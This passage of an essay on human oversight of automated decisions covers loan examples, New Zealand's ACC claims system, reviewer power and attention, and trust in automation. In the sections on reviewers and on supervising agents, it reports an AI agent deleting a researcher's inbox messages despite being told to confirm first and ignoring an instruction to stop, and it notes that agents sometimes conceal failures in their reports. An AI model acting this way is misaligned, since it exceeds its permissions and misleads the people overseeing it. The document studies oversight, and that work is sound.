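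The argument lacks a comparison with an officer working without a model. Suppose the officer gets 4% of applications wrong, or 400 in all. Each of the three arrangements then does better than the officer, yet Zerilli and colleagues' rule seems to exclude the 3% model from high-stakes decisions because it is only slightly more accurate. If the officer gets 1% wrong, or 100 in all, only the 0.5% model is an improvement. A bank that has never measured its officers' errors without a model does not know which case applies.

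There are good reasons to require a model to outperform people by some margin before automating a decision. A model may do worse in use than it did in testing, and a bank that has let its officers' skills lapse cannot easily return to human decisions. These reasons do not determine how large the margin should be, and Zerilli and colleagues give no figure. They also treat "better than human" and "near perfect" as the same standard. On a hard forecasting task where experts are wrong 40% of the time, a model that is wrong 25% of the time is much better than the experts but far from perfect.

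### Six principles for dividing a decision

Zerilli and colleagues offer six principles for designing a system that shares a decision with people. One of them, division of labour, requires a clear boundary between the person's part and the system's. Another, complementarity, requires that each part go to whichever does it better. For the shop owner's loan, software could have compared the stated turnover with the bank statements and found the extra zero at once. An officer could then have spent the time on the bakery owner's letter about the roadworks, which calls for judgement about whether the trouble is over.

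Dynamism means passing work back and forth when that helps. Co-evolution means leaving users room to adapt the system as their needs change. Pragmatism means fitting the system to existing practice, even where that looks old-fashioned, just as people kept their address books for a while after buying mobile phones. Context-sensitivity means deciding how much weight to give the other principles for each use.

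Only division of labour and complementarity bear directly on complacency. Dynamism helps with skills, but the rest is sensible advice for almost any software. Under complementarity, Zerilli and colleagues would effectively bar the person from interfering with the system's part, because people who adjust a system's outputs tend to introduce errors. An applicant who disputes that part would then have no one who could review it. A bank can avoid this by keeping officers out of the automated part in ordinary cases and letting a separate reviewer reopen it on appeal.

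### A system that can accept claims but not decline them

Zerilli and colleagues' main example is the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that runs New Zealand's compulsory no-fault insurance for accidental injuries. It receives about two million claims a year. Until 2018 its staff reviewed every claim by hand, although they accepted over 96% and could accept around 90% without further information, according to ACC's technical summary of the new system (ACC, 2018).

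Since September 2018, claims have gone through three automated checkpoints. The system confirms that the form is complete, searches the description of the accident for words that place it in a category such as "fall" or "rugby accident", and then determines whether ACC can accept the claim immediately. A claim that does not pass goes to a member of staff. Zerilli and colleagues write that a claim must be categorised to reach the last checkpoint, but ACC says it uses the category for statistics and injury prevention, not to approve claims. ACC's *How we assess claims* lists accidental deaths, hearing loss and serious injuries among the claims that always go to a person.

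The last checkpoint uses two statistical models, which ACC's consultants helped build from 12 million earlier claims. The first estimates the probability that a person would accept the claim. The diagnosis affects this score much more than everything else combined, but the score also depends on factors such as how late the claim arrived and how often ACC has accepted claims from the same clinic. ACC accepts claims that score high enough. For those that fall just short, the second model estimates how complex and expensive they will be, and ACC accepts the cheap ones because a closer look would not be worth the effort. ACC sends all other claims to staff.

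ACC considered neural networks and similar methods, which tend to be slightly more accurate, but chose a simpler kind of model because people could see how each input affected the score. The designers also made sure that unfamiliar claims would go to a person. Any diagnosis with fewer than 30 past claims has a weight of −1234.5, which is low enough to rule out automatic acceptance. If a claim lists both a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning, the whole claim goes to staff because of the poisoning.

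ACC's system cannot decline claims, a power that ACC reserved for its staff in a privacy assessment. Zerilli and colleagues admire this rule because it turns a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. If the system is too cautious, the claimant waits for a person to decide, and if it is too generous, ACC pays for a claim it need not have covered. They credit the design with division of labour, complementarity and context-sensitivity, and see no need for dynamism here.

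The rule also gives staff a job that people can do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, where a person takes over when a system reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, where the person has to notice that an output is wrong. ACC's assessors mostly do handover work, on claims that the system has left undecided. The system may still influence them, since they know that a referred claim is unusual in some way.

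Before the launch, the Otago Daily Times' *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process* quoted a critic who thought ACC's data on declined claims was inaccurate, which would matter because the model learned from past decisions. ACC's testing gives this some support. An expert examined 329 claims that staff had declined and the model would have accepted. The expert set aside 200 that other rules would have filtered out, and judged that staff had been right about 119 of the rest and wrong about 10. The model and staff disagreed on all of these claims, so the results don't show how often staff were wrong overall.

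### How the New Zealand system has performed

ACC's automatic claims system accepted 60% of 33,000 claims in its first week, according to RNZ's *ACC jobs could be at risk with new automatic system* (2018). According to internal reviews that ACC (2022) released after an information request, 1.18 million claims went from lodgement to acceptance automatically in the first year. ACC approved 65% of claims within an hour, compared with less than 20% before, but the average time to approve a simple claim fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5.

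Staff checked about 650 automatically accepted claims a week. By October 2019 they had checked 37,000 and found seven that ACC should have declined, or 0.02%. The consultants had recommended rebuilding the models if more than 30 claims in 20,000 were wrongly accepted, and the highest number ACC recorded was five. Rates of automatic acceptance were similar for men and women and across ethnic groups. A review in December 2020 found that accuracy remained well within the limit.

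These results are impressive, but the check depends on people monitoring a very reliable system. A wrong acceptance is counted only if a checker doubts the claim and forwards it to the assessors, who then decline it. At the recorded rate, the whole team would find one every eight weeks. Checkers who find errors so rarely are likely to miss some, so the true number may well be higher. However, ACC told its checkers that they would receive claims that had scored just above the threshold, where one would expect the most mistakes. It also told them the check was probably temporary and would end once the business had confidence in the system.

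ACC also increased the share of claims it accepted automatically. Its first target was 70% of non-specialist claims, which left its assessors with more than they could comfortably handle. Because of this workload, and because the automatic decisions were proving accurate, ACC lowered the required score until the share reached 90% in early 2019. It raised the target to 95% during the Covid-19 lockdown, dropped it to 93% and then went back to 95%. The December 2020 review noted interest in referring even fewer claims to people, but advised against lowering the required score further.

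In ACC's tests before the launch, lowering the threshold barely changed overall accuracy, but the additional diagnoses accepted were much more likely to be declined later. With the threshold set to accept 80% of diagnoses, ACC had later declined 218 out of 102,718. At 90%, it had later declined 409 out of 115,558, and overall accuracy fell from 99.79% to 99.65%. The additional 12,840 diagnoses included 191 of the later declines, a rate of about 1.5%, compared with 0.2% for the others. Most later declines resulted from new information, so the model's real error rates were lower, but the expert's examination confirmed that mistakes became more common as the threshold fell.

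Most of the wrongly accepted claims that staff found described an accident that could not have caused the injury. The system could not detect this. The 2019 review pointed out the gap, and the 2020 review repeated the point in almost the same words.

The software that sorts accidents into categories had more trouble. It reduced words to their stems and confused "bit" with "bite", so it attributed some injuries to animals when a bit of something had hit the claimant. ACC adjusted 31 of its 229 category models after finding that the changed categories distorted its estimates of how well injury prevention was working. No claimant lost cover as a result, but a part of the process that doesn't harm claimants may still matter to people who use the data.

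A claimant who cannot be refused automatically can still be refused after a referral if the time for a cover decision expires. ACC figures show that refusals for this reason rose from 2,227 among claims lodged in 2018 to 9,136 among those lodged in 2025. ACC may decline a claim this way when it is waiting for medical notes or an assessment, or when the claimant has stopped responding. The figures do not show that automation caused the increase, but anyone copying the New Zealand design should track both automatic refusals and refusals due to delay.

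ACC's wider performance has worsened. Its pool of long-term claims grew from 11,456 in 2014/15 to 24,549 in 2024/25, according to ACC. Finity's *External Review of Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025), which the government commissioned, attributed the decline to many causes, including a new approach to case management, the pandemic and slower access to treatment. These causes mostly affect claims after ACC has accepted them, so the decline is weak evidence against the acceptance system.

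Finity did report problems with a different automated tool, which assigned accepted claims to recovery teams. The tool put claims in the wrong categories, and ACC is replacing it. If it underestimated a claimant's needs, the claimant might get too little help, and if it overestimated them, it used up a case manager's time. At ACC, the automated decision that worked well was the one whose designers had found a fairly harmless way for it to fail.

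### What a reliability threshold leaves out

An average error rate can hide errors that fall on one group. The invented bank's model, with its 0.5% error rate, makes 50 errors in 10,000 applications. If all 50 involve the 500 applicants who run seasonal businesses, those applicants face an error rate of 10%, and no officer is looking out for them because the model has a good record. The bank would need to test the threshold separately for each kind of applicant it can identify. ACC's comparisons by gender and ethnicity are a start, but they compare acceptance rates, and two groups with the same acceptance rate can have very different numbers of mistakes.

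A system's reliability also changes over time. A credit model that learned from years of low interest rates may do badly when rates rise, and by then its reviewers will have stopped paying attention. Software faults can also spread quickly across many cases, whereas a tired officer makes mistakes one file at a time. In Insurance News' *Claims automation can be ‘risk multiplier’*, an official at Australia's financial complaints authority describes single errors in a rule or template that produced hundreds of wrong outcomes, often before anyone noticed.

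Someone must therefore still watch the system as a whole, even if it passes the threshold and no longer needs a person to check each case. In what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, developers or specialists look at results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system when they see a problem. ACC, for example, monitored wrong acceptances over a rolling 30-week period and set a level at which it would rebuild its models. But it admitted that it could not easily track changes in the information behind the scores, so it might have learned of a problem only after the results had changed.

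Wrong acceptances also do harm. At ACC, the cost falls mainly on the people who pay levies and taxes, and ACC was comfortable with early approvals because it could revisit them. In lending, the borrower may suffer as well, so a bank cannot make its decisions low-stakes just by copying ACC's rule. A system that could only approve loans would not have protected the shop owner from the oversized loan.

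Systems have probably passed the threshold for some tasks already. Accepting claims for simple sprains and cuts is a good candidate, though ACC has not published how often its staff wrongly accepted such claims, so the system cannot be compared directly with them. Delaying automation in such cases keeps claimants waiting and assessors busy with work that hardly needs them. But a system can pass the threshold for some cases and fall far short of it for others. In the 2026 experiment *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the model was wrong on most of the questions that it passed to people. An organisation should therefore ask which cases a system handles well enough to decide without human review, and whether the system can identify the others.

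### Consequence and reversibility

Many frameworks assign human oversight by how much harm a decision could do and pay little attention to the system's reliability. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend a human in the loop for high- or medium-risk systems and a human on the loop for low-risk ones. They also describe a "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. Regulators like this kind of scheme, and its appeal is obvious, since people should pay most attention where mistakes are worst.

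The risk-based approach can conflict with Zerilli and colleagues' advice. If a model is right 97% of the time about large business loans, the risk-based approach would have an officer approve each loan. Zerilli and colleagues would expect that officer to stop checking, and would tell the bank to divide the decision or do without the model. If they are right, the risk-based approach requires human approval where the bank most needs it to work, but doesn't account for whether it will.

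A bank has to consider both the consequences of a mistake and the system's reliability. The consequences determine how many missed errors the bank can tolerate, while reliability affects whether an officer's approval will reduce them. When a decision is serious and the model is poor, an officer should decide without relying on it. Serious decisions with a fairly good model are the hardest case, and the one in which the bank has the most to gain from dividing the work. For trivial decisions, it matters little whether anyone is paying attention.

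An organisation can reverse a mistake only if somebody discovers it. Someone who is wrongly refused a loan or a benefit knows about the refusal and has a reason to complain, though many won't, but someone who wrongly receives one has no such reason. An organisation that automates acceptance must therefore look for its own mistakes, as ACC did with its weekly checks.

A decision can also be reversed too late to help. ACC now uses AI to identify long-term claimants whose cases might benefit from further staff review, according to Insurance Business' *ACC's use of AI for claimants draws advocate concern*. An advocate quoted in Insurance Business' *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use* said that people who challenge the end of their support wait at least six to eight months for an independent review, and that some face serious hardship in the meantime. There is no evidence that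 the AI selected these people wrongly. But its output, unlike the acceptance system's, can start a process that ends someone's income. A staff member who defers to it could cause harm that a successful appeal would not fully undo.

For a lender, a refusal is often easier to reverse than an approval. The bank can reopen a refused application the next day, but a borrower who has spent the money can't easily return it. This is a reason to limit automatic approval to small loans for which the software can check the applicant's figures against bank records, and to let officers decide larger ones. Refusals should still go to a person if delay would harm the applicant, such as a bakery that has to pay its suppliers on Friday.

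## Giving reviewers a power to override that they can use

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and the job centres had little to offer the third group, which held roughly 30% of people. Clerks could reject the computer's result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

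The scores were probably not accurate enough to justify so low a rate, since 44% of job centres in a government evaluation called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, and also to clerks' fear of trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how well staff could oversee the same system.

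The Polish clerks had a formal right to override but little practical ability to use it. Laws tend to describe the formal right. In ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, the law professor Talia Gillis quotes two examples. The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act would require that a person be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a high-risk system's output, and a Washington State law requires "the authority to alter the decision under review". EU data-protection guidelines call for more than "a token gesture", but according to *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), nobody has yet fully defined what makes a person's involvement meaningful.

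### What an effective reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the use. Causal power, knowledge and self-control together also make a person morally responsible for the outcome.

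The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, builds on these conditions in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The briefing lists assumptions organisations wrongly make about human oversight, including that the person present has the authority to decide and that a working override mechanism exists.

Causal power means the reviewer can change the outcome. A loan officer has it if rejecting a recommendation changes what the applicant receives and no manager or later step restores the original result. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. It also cites the algorithm that England's exam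 regulator used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

A similar dispute arose over American health insurers' use of an algorithm that predicts how long patients will need nursing care. The Association of Health Care Journalists, summarising an investigation by the news site STAT, reports that clinicians had to follow the algorithm's guidance even when they disagreed. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee about a patient whose doctors and therapists had recommended 30 days of daily therapy. The algorithm predicted a stay of 14.2 to 17.8 days, the insurer issued a denial on day 16, and coverage ended two days later. The firms that use the algorithm reply that it is only a guide and that people make every final denial. One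 case can't settle who is right, but if clinicians had to follow the prediction, their power to override it was a pseudo-option.

Software can remove a person's causal power without any manager being involved. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. A system can ignore an instruction, so a control has to work even when that happens.

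Epistemic access requires the reviewer to know enough to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it. A loan officer needs the applicant's documents, a clear account of what the model leaves out, and an understanding of what each button does. The EDPS describes a Spanish tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its output and were unsure how much weight to give it. Reviewers also lack epistemic access when they are given the wrong information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who approves such a request to run a script authorises everything in the script without being shown it.

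Self-control means the reviewer can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Tiredness and boredom undermine it. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers worked with a coding agent that kept asking for permission to run commands, and the experimenters replaced one request with an obviously dangerous one. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Telling people to concentrate is unlikely to reverse such a decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to stimulating work and job autonomy.

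The EDPS describes this condition somewhat differently, as the reviewer's agency to override the system when appropriate. Fear can limit that agency. An alert officer who sees the mistake may still approve the loan because of what happened to a colleague who overrode the system.

Reviewers with fitting intentions want to reduce the risks they are responsible for and give proper weight to the other interests involved. Management targets can undermine these intentions. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian government system known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because management's targets prioritized volume over accuracy.

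In an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. According to the European Commission's summary, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness in interviews, so a failure to notice the discrimination may not fully explain the result. A bank that pays its officers a commission on approved loans should expect them to be less keen to find the extra zero in the shop owner's turnover. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody review an output if they benefit from its approval.

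### How many minutes a file gets

An organisation can use simple arithmetic to check one of these conditions, that reviewers have enough time. Suppose a bank has four reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on files, and its model produces 1,200 recommendations a day. The reviewers have 1,680 minutes between them, or 1.4 minutes a file. That is long enough to read the recommendation and click, but not to compare the stated turnover with six months of bank statements. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the bank would need 200 hours of reviewing a day, or 29 reviewers.

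The bank could instead send the reviewers fewer files. If they see only 120, they have 14 minutes for each. Suppose that 60 of the 1,200 recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers notice 20% of the errors in the files they see when they have 1.4 minutes per file and 80% when they have 14. The number of errors they catch then depends on how well the bank selects the files.

| Files reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors missed |
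|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 120, chosen by a good rule | 45 | 36 | 24 |
| 120, chosen at random | 6 | about 5 | about 55 |

With these figures, selection is better than full review only if the 120 files contain more than 15 of the 60 errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents, treating a reviewer's attention as limited. A reviewer who gets five requests reads each carefully, but after approving three hundred is likely to approve a malicious one too, so the safest number of requests is below the maximum.

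The obvious way to select files for review is to choose those on which the model is least confident. Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal version, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. The system acts on its own when the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses when it contains more. On certain tasks, limiting people's choice to such a set made their decisions more accurate.

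Both rules fail when the model is wrong but has high confidence. The extra zero made the shop look like a thriving business, so the model may well have had more confidence in that loan than in most. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person, because it may not detect that they are unusual. The bank therefore also needs selection rules that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as sending reviewers every file in which the stated turnover doesn't match the bank statements.

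The bank should also review some of the remaining files at random. If the reviewers take 20 of the 1,080 files that the good rule leaves out, their time per file falls from 14 minutes to 12, and they will come across one of the 15 hidden errors about every four days. That protects very few applicants. As the EDPS points out, a sample does nothing for people whose files nobody picks, and reviewers often see sampled decisions only after they have taken effect. But over a few months the bank would learn what kinds of mistakes its rule misses.

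### Why agreeing is safer than overriding

Suppose a loan officer has time to read a file and suspects that the model is wrong. If the officer overrides it and the loan goes bad, the record shows that a person rejected the model's advice, whereas an officer who agrees to a bad loan has followed procedure and the mistake is the model's. An officer who correctly overrides the model to refuse a loan may get no credit, because the bank never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it.

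Let *q* be the officer's estimate of the probability that the model is wrong. Let *K* be the harm to the officer from a mistaken override, *k* the harm from mistakenly agreeing, and *e* the extra effort of overriding. An officer who considered only these would override when *q* is greater than (*K* + *e*) / (*K* + *k*). If *K* is 10 and *k* and *e* are both 1, the officer would have to be more than 100% certain that the model is wrong, and so would never override. If the bank treated both mistakes alike, so that *k* was also 10, the threshold would fall to 55%.

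Real officers also care about applicants and doing good work, so few will be this calculating. But the threshold that serves applicants depends on how much each mistake harms them, and there is no reason for the officer's private threshold to match it. The balance of blame can also shift after a scandal, when an officer who only agreed with the algorithm may end up in the moral crumple zone, but very few loans attract that much attention.

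An interface can make it harder to disagree with a recommendation. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* objects to such "design nudges".

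In a reply published by the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Home Office says that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The absence of targets matters, given the effect targets had in Australia, but it doesn't reduce the work of rejecting a recommendation. The documents show how the tool is designed, but not how often its design leads officials to accept bad recommendations. Still, the time limits seem to be the wrong way round. Accepting a recommendation can lead to action against somebody, so officials should have at least as long to reconsider an acceptance as a rejection.

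### Reject, amend, pause or undo

Many systems let reviewers only approve or reject a recommendation. Rejection suits a recommendation that is plainly wrong, provided the file doesn't go back to the same model with the same data, which would produce the same answer. When a reviewer rejects a loan recommendation, the application should go to someone who decides without the model.

Amendment is better when the fault is in a detail. The officer who spots the extra zero should be able to correct the turnover and run the model again. Letting officers change the score tends to add errors, so it is safer to let them correct the facts. Some agent platforms already separate approval from amendment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a user to confirm an action or return control so that a person can change the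 details first.

An officer who suspects an error but can't yet show one needs a way to pause the decision. A pause needs less evidence than a rejection because it does little harm if the suspicion is mistaken. The earlier test of whether overrides reduce total harm also applies to pauses. If a day's delay does a tenth as much harm as a wrong decision, and the officer can settle the question within that day, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 9%. Somebody also needs the power to pause the whole model, because correcting the same fault in five files doesn't prevent it in the next five hundred.

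Being able to undo a decision helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A bank can allow time for this by waiting a day before it pays out a large loan, and it should show officers when that period ends. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and they likewise recommend making it clearer which of an agent's actions users can reverse. One interviewee relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable but still preferred to delete files personally.

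### Reasons, second signatures and defaults

A written reason for each override helps the bank learn and discourages officers from overriding on a hunch. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after an override may accept a wrong output because they doubt they could justify changing it. A bank can keep most of the benefit by asking for one line on what fact the model missed. It should also ask for a similar line in a random selection of cases where the officer accepts the model's output, so that agreeing is not always quicker.

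The EDPS favours having a second person check critical decisions. A second reviewer who sees the first one's decision can question the reasoning, but may also defer to it. Two people who decide separately can't influence each other. Either way, the second check takes time, and if the four reviewers in the example had to read every file twice, they would have 42 seconds for each reading. Requiring a second signature only for overrides would be worse, because it would make disagreeing with the algorithm harder and leave every decision that agrees with it unchecked. It makes more sense to require a second signature for large loans, whichever way the first officer decides.

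The bank must also decide what happens when nobody acts. If a recommendation takes effect once a deadline passes, the officer is no longer in the loop but only on the loop whenever the office is busy. If the loan is refused automatically instead, the bakery owner would lose it because an officer was ill, even though refusal may look cautious to the bank. In lending, the best default is usually to hold the file, pass it to another officer after a fixed time and tell the applicant about the delay. Holding is less safe in trading, where prices move during the wait. The EDPS notes that the colours used to display a decision can incline people to accept it hastily, so the look of the screen can also act as a default.

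### Reviewing the work of an agent

Someone who supervises an AI agent faces all these difficulties and has far more to read. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's written reasoning, plans, tool choices, instructions to those tools and outputs, all of which can appear faster than anyone can follow. The agent's own summary is an imperfect substitute because agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports.

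Many users respond by reading less. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. In the study of file problems, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had turned off approval requests.

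Yan's experiment shows how setting rules in advance to reduce the burden on reviewers can fail. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action separately. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for those who approved each one. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved most of what the agent asked for. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

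Another approach is to let software check most actions. In Anthropic's study, the 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while its automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because the projects were not their own, but the gap is still very large. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so having people approve every command as well would have added little. People who saw only a handful of doubtful commands might have done better, but the study did not test that.

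People do seem to push back when they can judge what they are shown. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also easier to assess because they show what the agent is trying to do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. If an agent prepares a loan file, the request "send offer letter" looks harmless even if the agent misread the turnover ten steps earlier.

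Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work before presenting it all for review, while software checks whatever needs no judgement. For the loan, this would mean one review before the offer goes out, with each important figure shown beside the document it came from. The officer would also need to be able to reject either a single step or the agent's whole approach, a distinction Salerno and colleagues recommend. If the officer could reject only a step, an agent barred from using one unreliable source for the turnover could try another.

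## How people come to trust an automated system, and how they stop

A loan officer who has the time, documents and authority to override a model still has to judge when to doubt it. People err by trusting automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

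In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, distinct from reliance, and apply the term to people as well as machines. A person's beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which then shapes whether the person intends to rely on the system.

### What trust responds to

Lee and See group the reasons people trust an automated system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. A loan officer might trust a model because most of the loans it recommended were repaid, because it compares each shop that applies with similar shops, or because the bank built it for small, routine loans. That purpose also gives the officer a reason to doubt the model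 when it recommends an unusually large loan, even if its record is good.

Trust between people often begins with predictable behaviour and only later becomes faith in the other person's motives. With machines the order can be reversed. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read about the purpose of an automatic controller had a high level of faith in it before they had seen much of its performance. A new loan officer is in a similar position after a morning's introduction to the bank's model, so the bank's description may determine how much the officer trusts the model at first.

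Trust is more stable when it rests on several grounds than on one. If an officer trusts a model only because it has a good record, a bad month removes the reason to trust it. An officer who also knows that the model performs badly on seasonal businesses, such as ice-cream shops, can attribute the bad month to them and continue to trust the model on the rest.

People base trust partly on calculation, but they also judge a system by its category and reputation, and Lee and See think that feelings have the most influence. In one study, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven people affected by decisions made with them. Their trust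 in a system depended more on the other people involved than on the system's features. With only fourteen interviewees, recruited partly through friends and colleagues, the study can't establish how common this is. But it is a reason to be careful with the question "do you trust the model?", since the answer may be about the bank or the software vendor. *Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance* (Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral, 2026) lists the model, the bank and the vendor as possible objects of trust.

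Researchers also distinguish three layers of trust by their source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and risk. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or from what the person has heard about it. The evidence doesn't clearly support hiring sceptics as reviewers. In a 1993 experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale meant to measure complacency detected 53.4% of an automatic routine's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs more research.

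### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that is higher than the system deserves and "distrust" for trust that is lower. They also describe two other ways trust can fit a system well or badly.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's capability. Specificity is whether that trust attaches to a particular part of the system, or to its condition at a particular time, rather than to the system as a whole. Suppose a model is right about 99% of ordinary shops and 80% of seasonal ones, and one applicant in ten is seasonal, so it is right about 97% of the time overall. An officer who trusts it at 97% on every file looks perfectly calibrated but trusts it far too much on the seasonal shops, because their trust lacks specificity. If the officer knows that seasonal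 shops are harder but lowers their trust for those shops only to 95%, the resolution is poor.

People can trust some parts of a system more than others when they can see the parts separately. In simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. People who see only a loan model's overall recommendation have less chance to learn which of its parts deserve trust.

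Trust also takes time to catch up with a change. Lee and Moray, whose experiments in the 1990s used a simulated pasteurisation plant, found that a first-order differential equation described how operators' trust changed. In a simplified version, the gap between a person's trust and the level the system now deserves shrinks exponentially:

gap after time *t* = initial gap × e^(−*t*/τ)

Here τ is the time constant, which measures how slowly the person's trust adjusts. If τ were ten working days, 37% of the gap would remain after two weeks and about 5% after six. Officers would keep trusting the model too much for weeks after an update that made it worse, and would trust it too little after a repair. Lee and Moray's full equations accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance.

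The simplified formula gives good and bad performance equal weight, but a system's worst behaviour affects people's trust more than its ordinary behaviour. A system that starts badly and improves also earns less trust than one that starts well and declines. Predictability matters too, since a small fault with unpredictable results reduced operators' trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error, probably because operators could learn to correct for the large one. Trust does not collapse at any single level of reliability. Lee and See found estimates of 60%, 70% and 90% in different studies.

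### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two behaviours that result from too much or too little trust in automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to complacency or automation bias. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They used a third term, abuse, for what designers and managers do when they automate a task without considering how this will affect the performance of the people who work with the automation. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

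Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers have overlooked how rare the problem is that the alarm is meant to detect. Suppose that 50 of a bank's 10,000 applications contain a false turnover figure, and that a warning light detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other applications. It will flag 45 applications correctly and about 498 wrongly, so only about one warning in 12 is real. An officer who learns to ignore the light is responding reasonably to experience, but will miss the extra zero in the shop owner's turnover even when the light flags it. Raising the threshold for a warning would reduce the false alarms but also let more false figures through.

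Disuse can perpetuate itself, because people who distrust a system don't use it and so don't learn when it has improved. This is a serious problem with a device such as an automatic pump controller, which operators can't observe while they control the pump by hand. A loan officer can see a lending model's recommendation without following it. But if the officer refuses the loan, no one learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the officer may keep distrusting a model that is reliable.

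Lee and See point out that checking takes time and effort, and that it can be sensible to rely on a system that will sometimes be wrong, so an error does not prove misuse. A loan officer who skips the bank statements for a very small loan may be using limited time well. Skipping them for a loan that could ruin the borrower is misuse, even if the model happens to be right.

### Losing trust after an error

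*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react when they see an algorithm make mistakes. In one of them, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Some made 15 practice forecasts and learned the results, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

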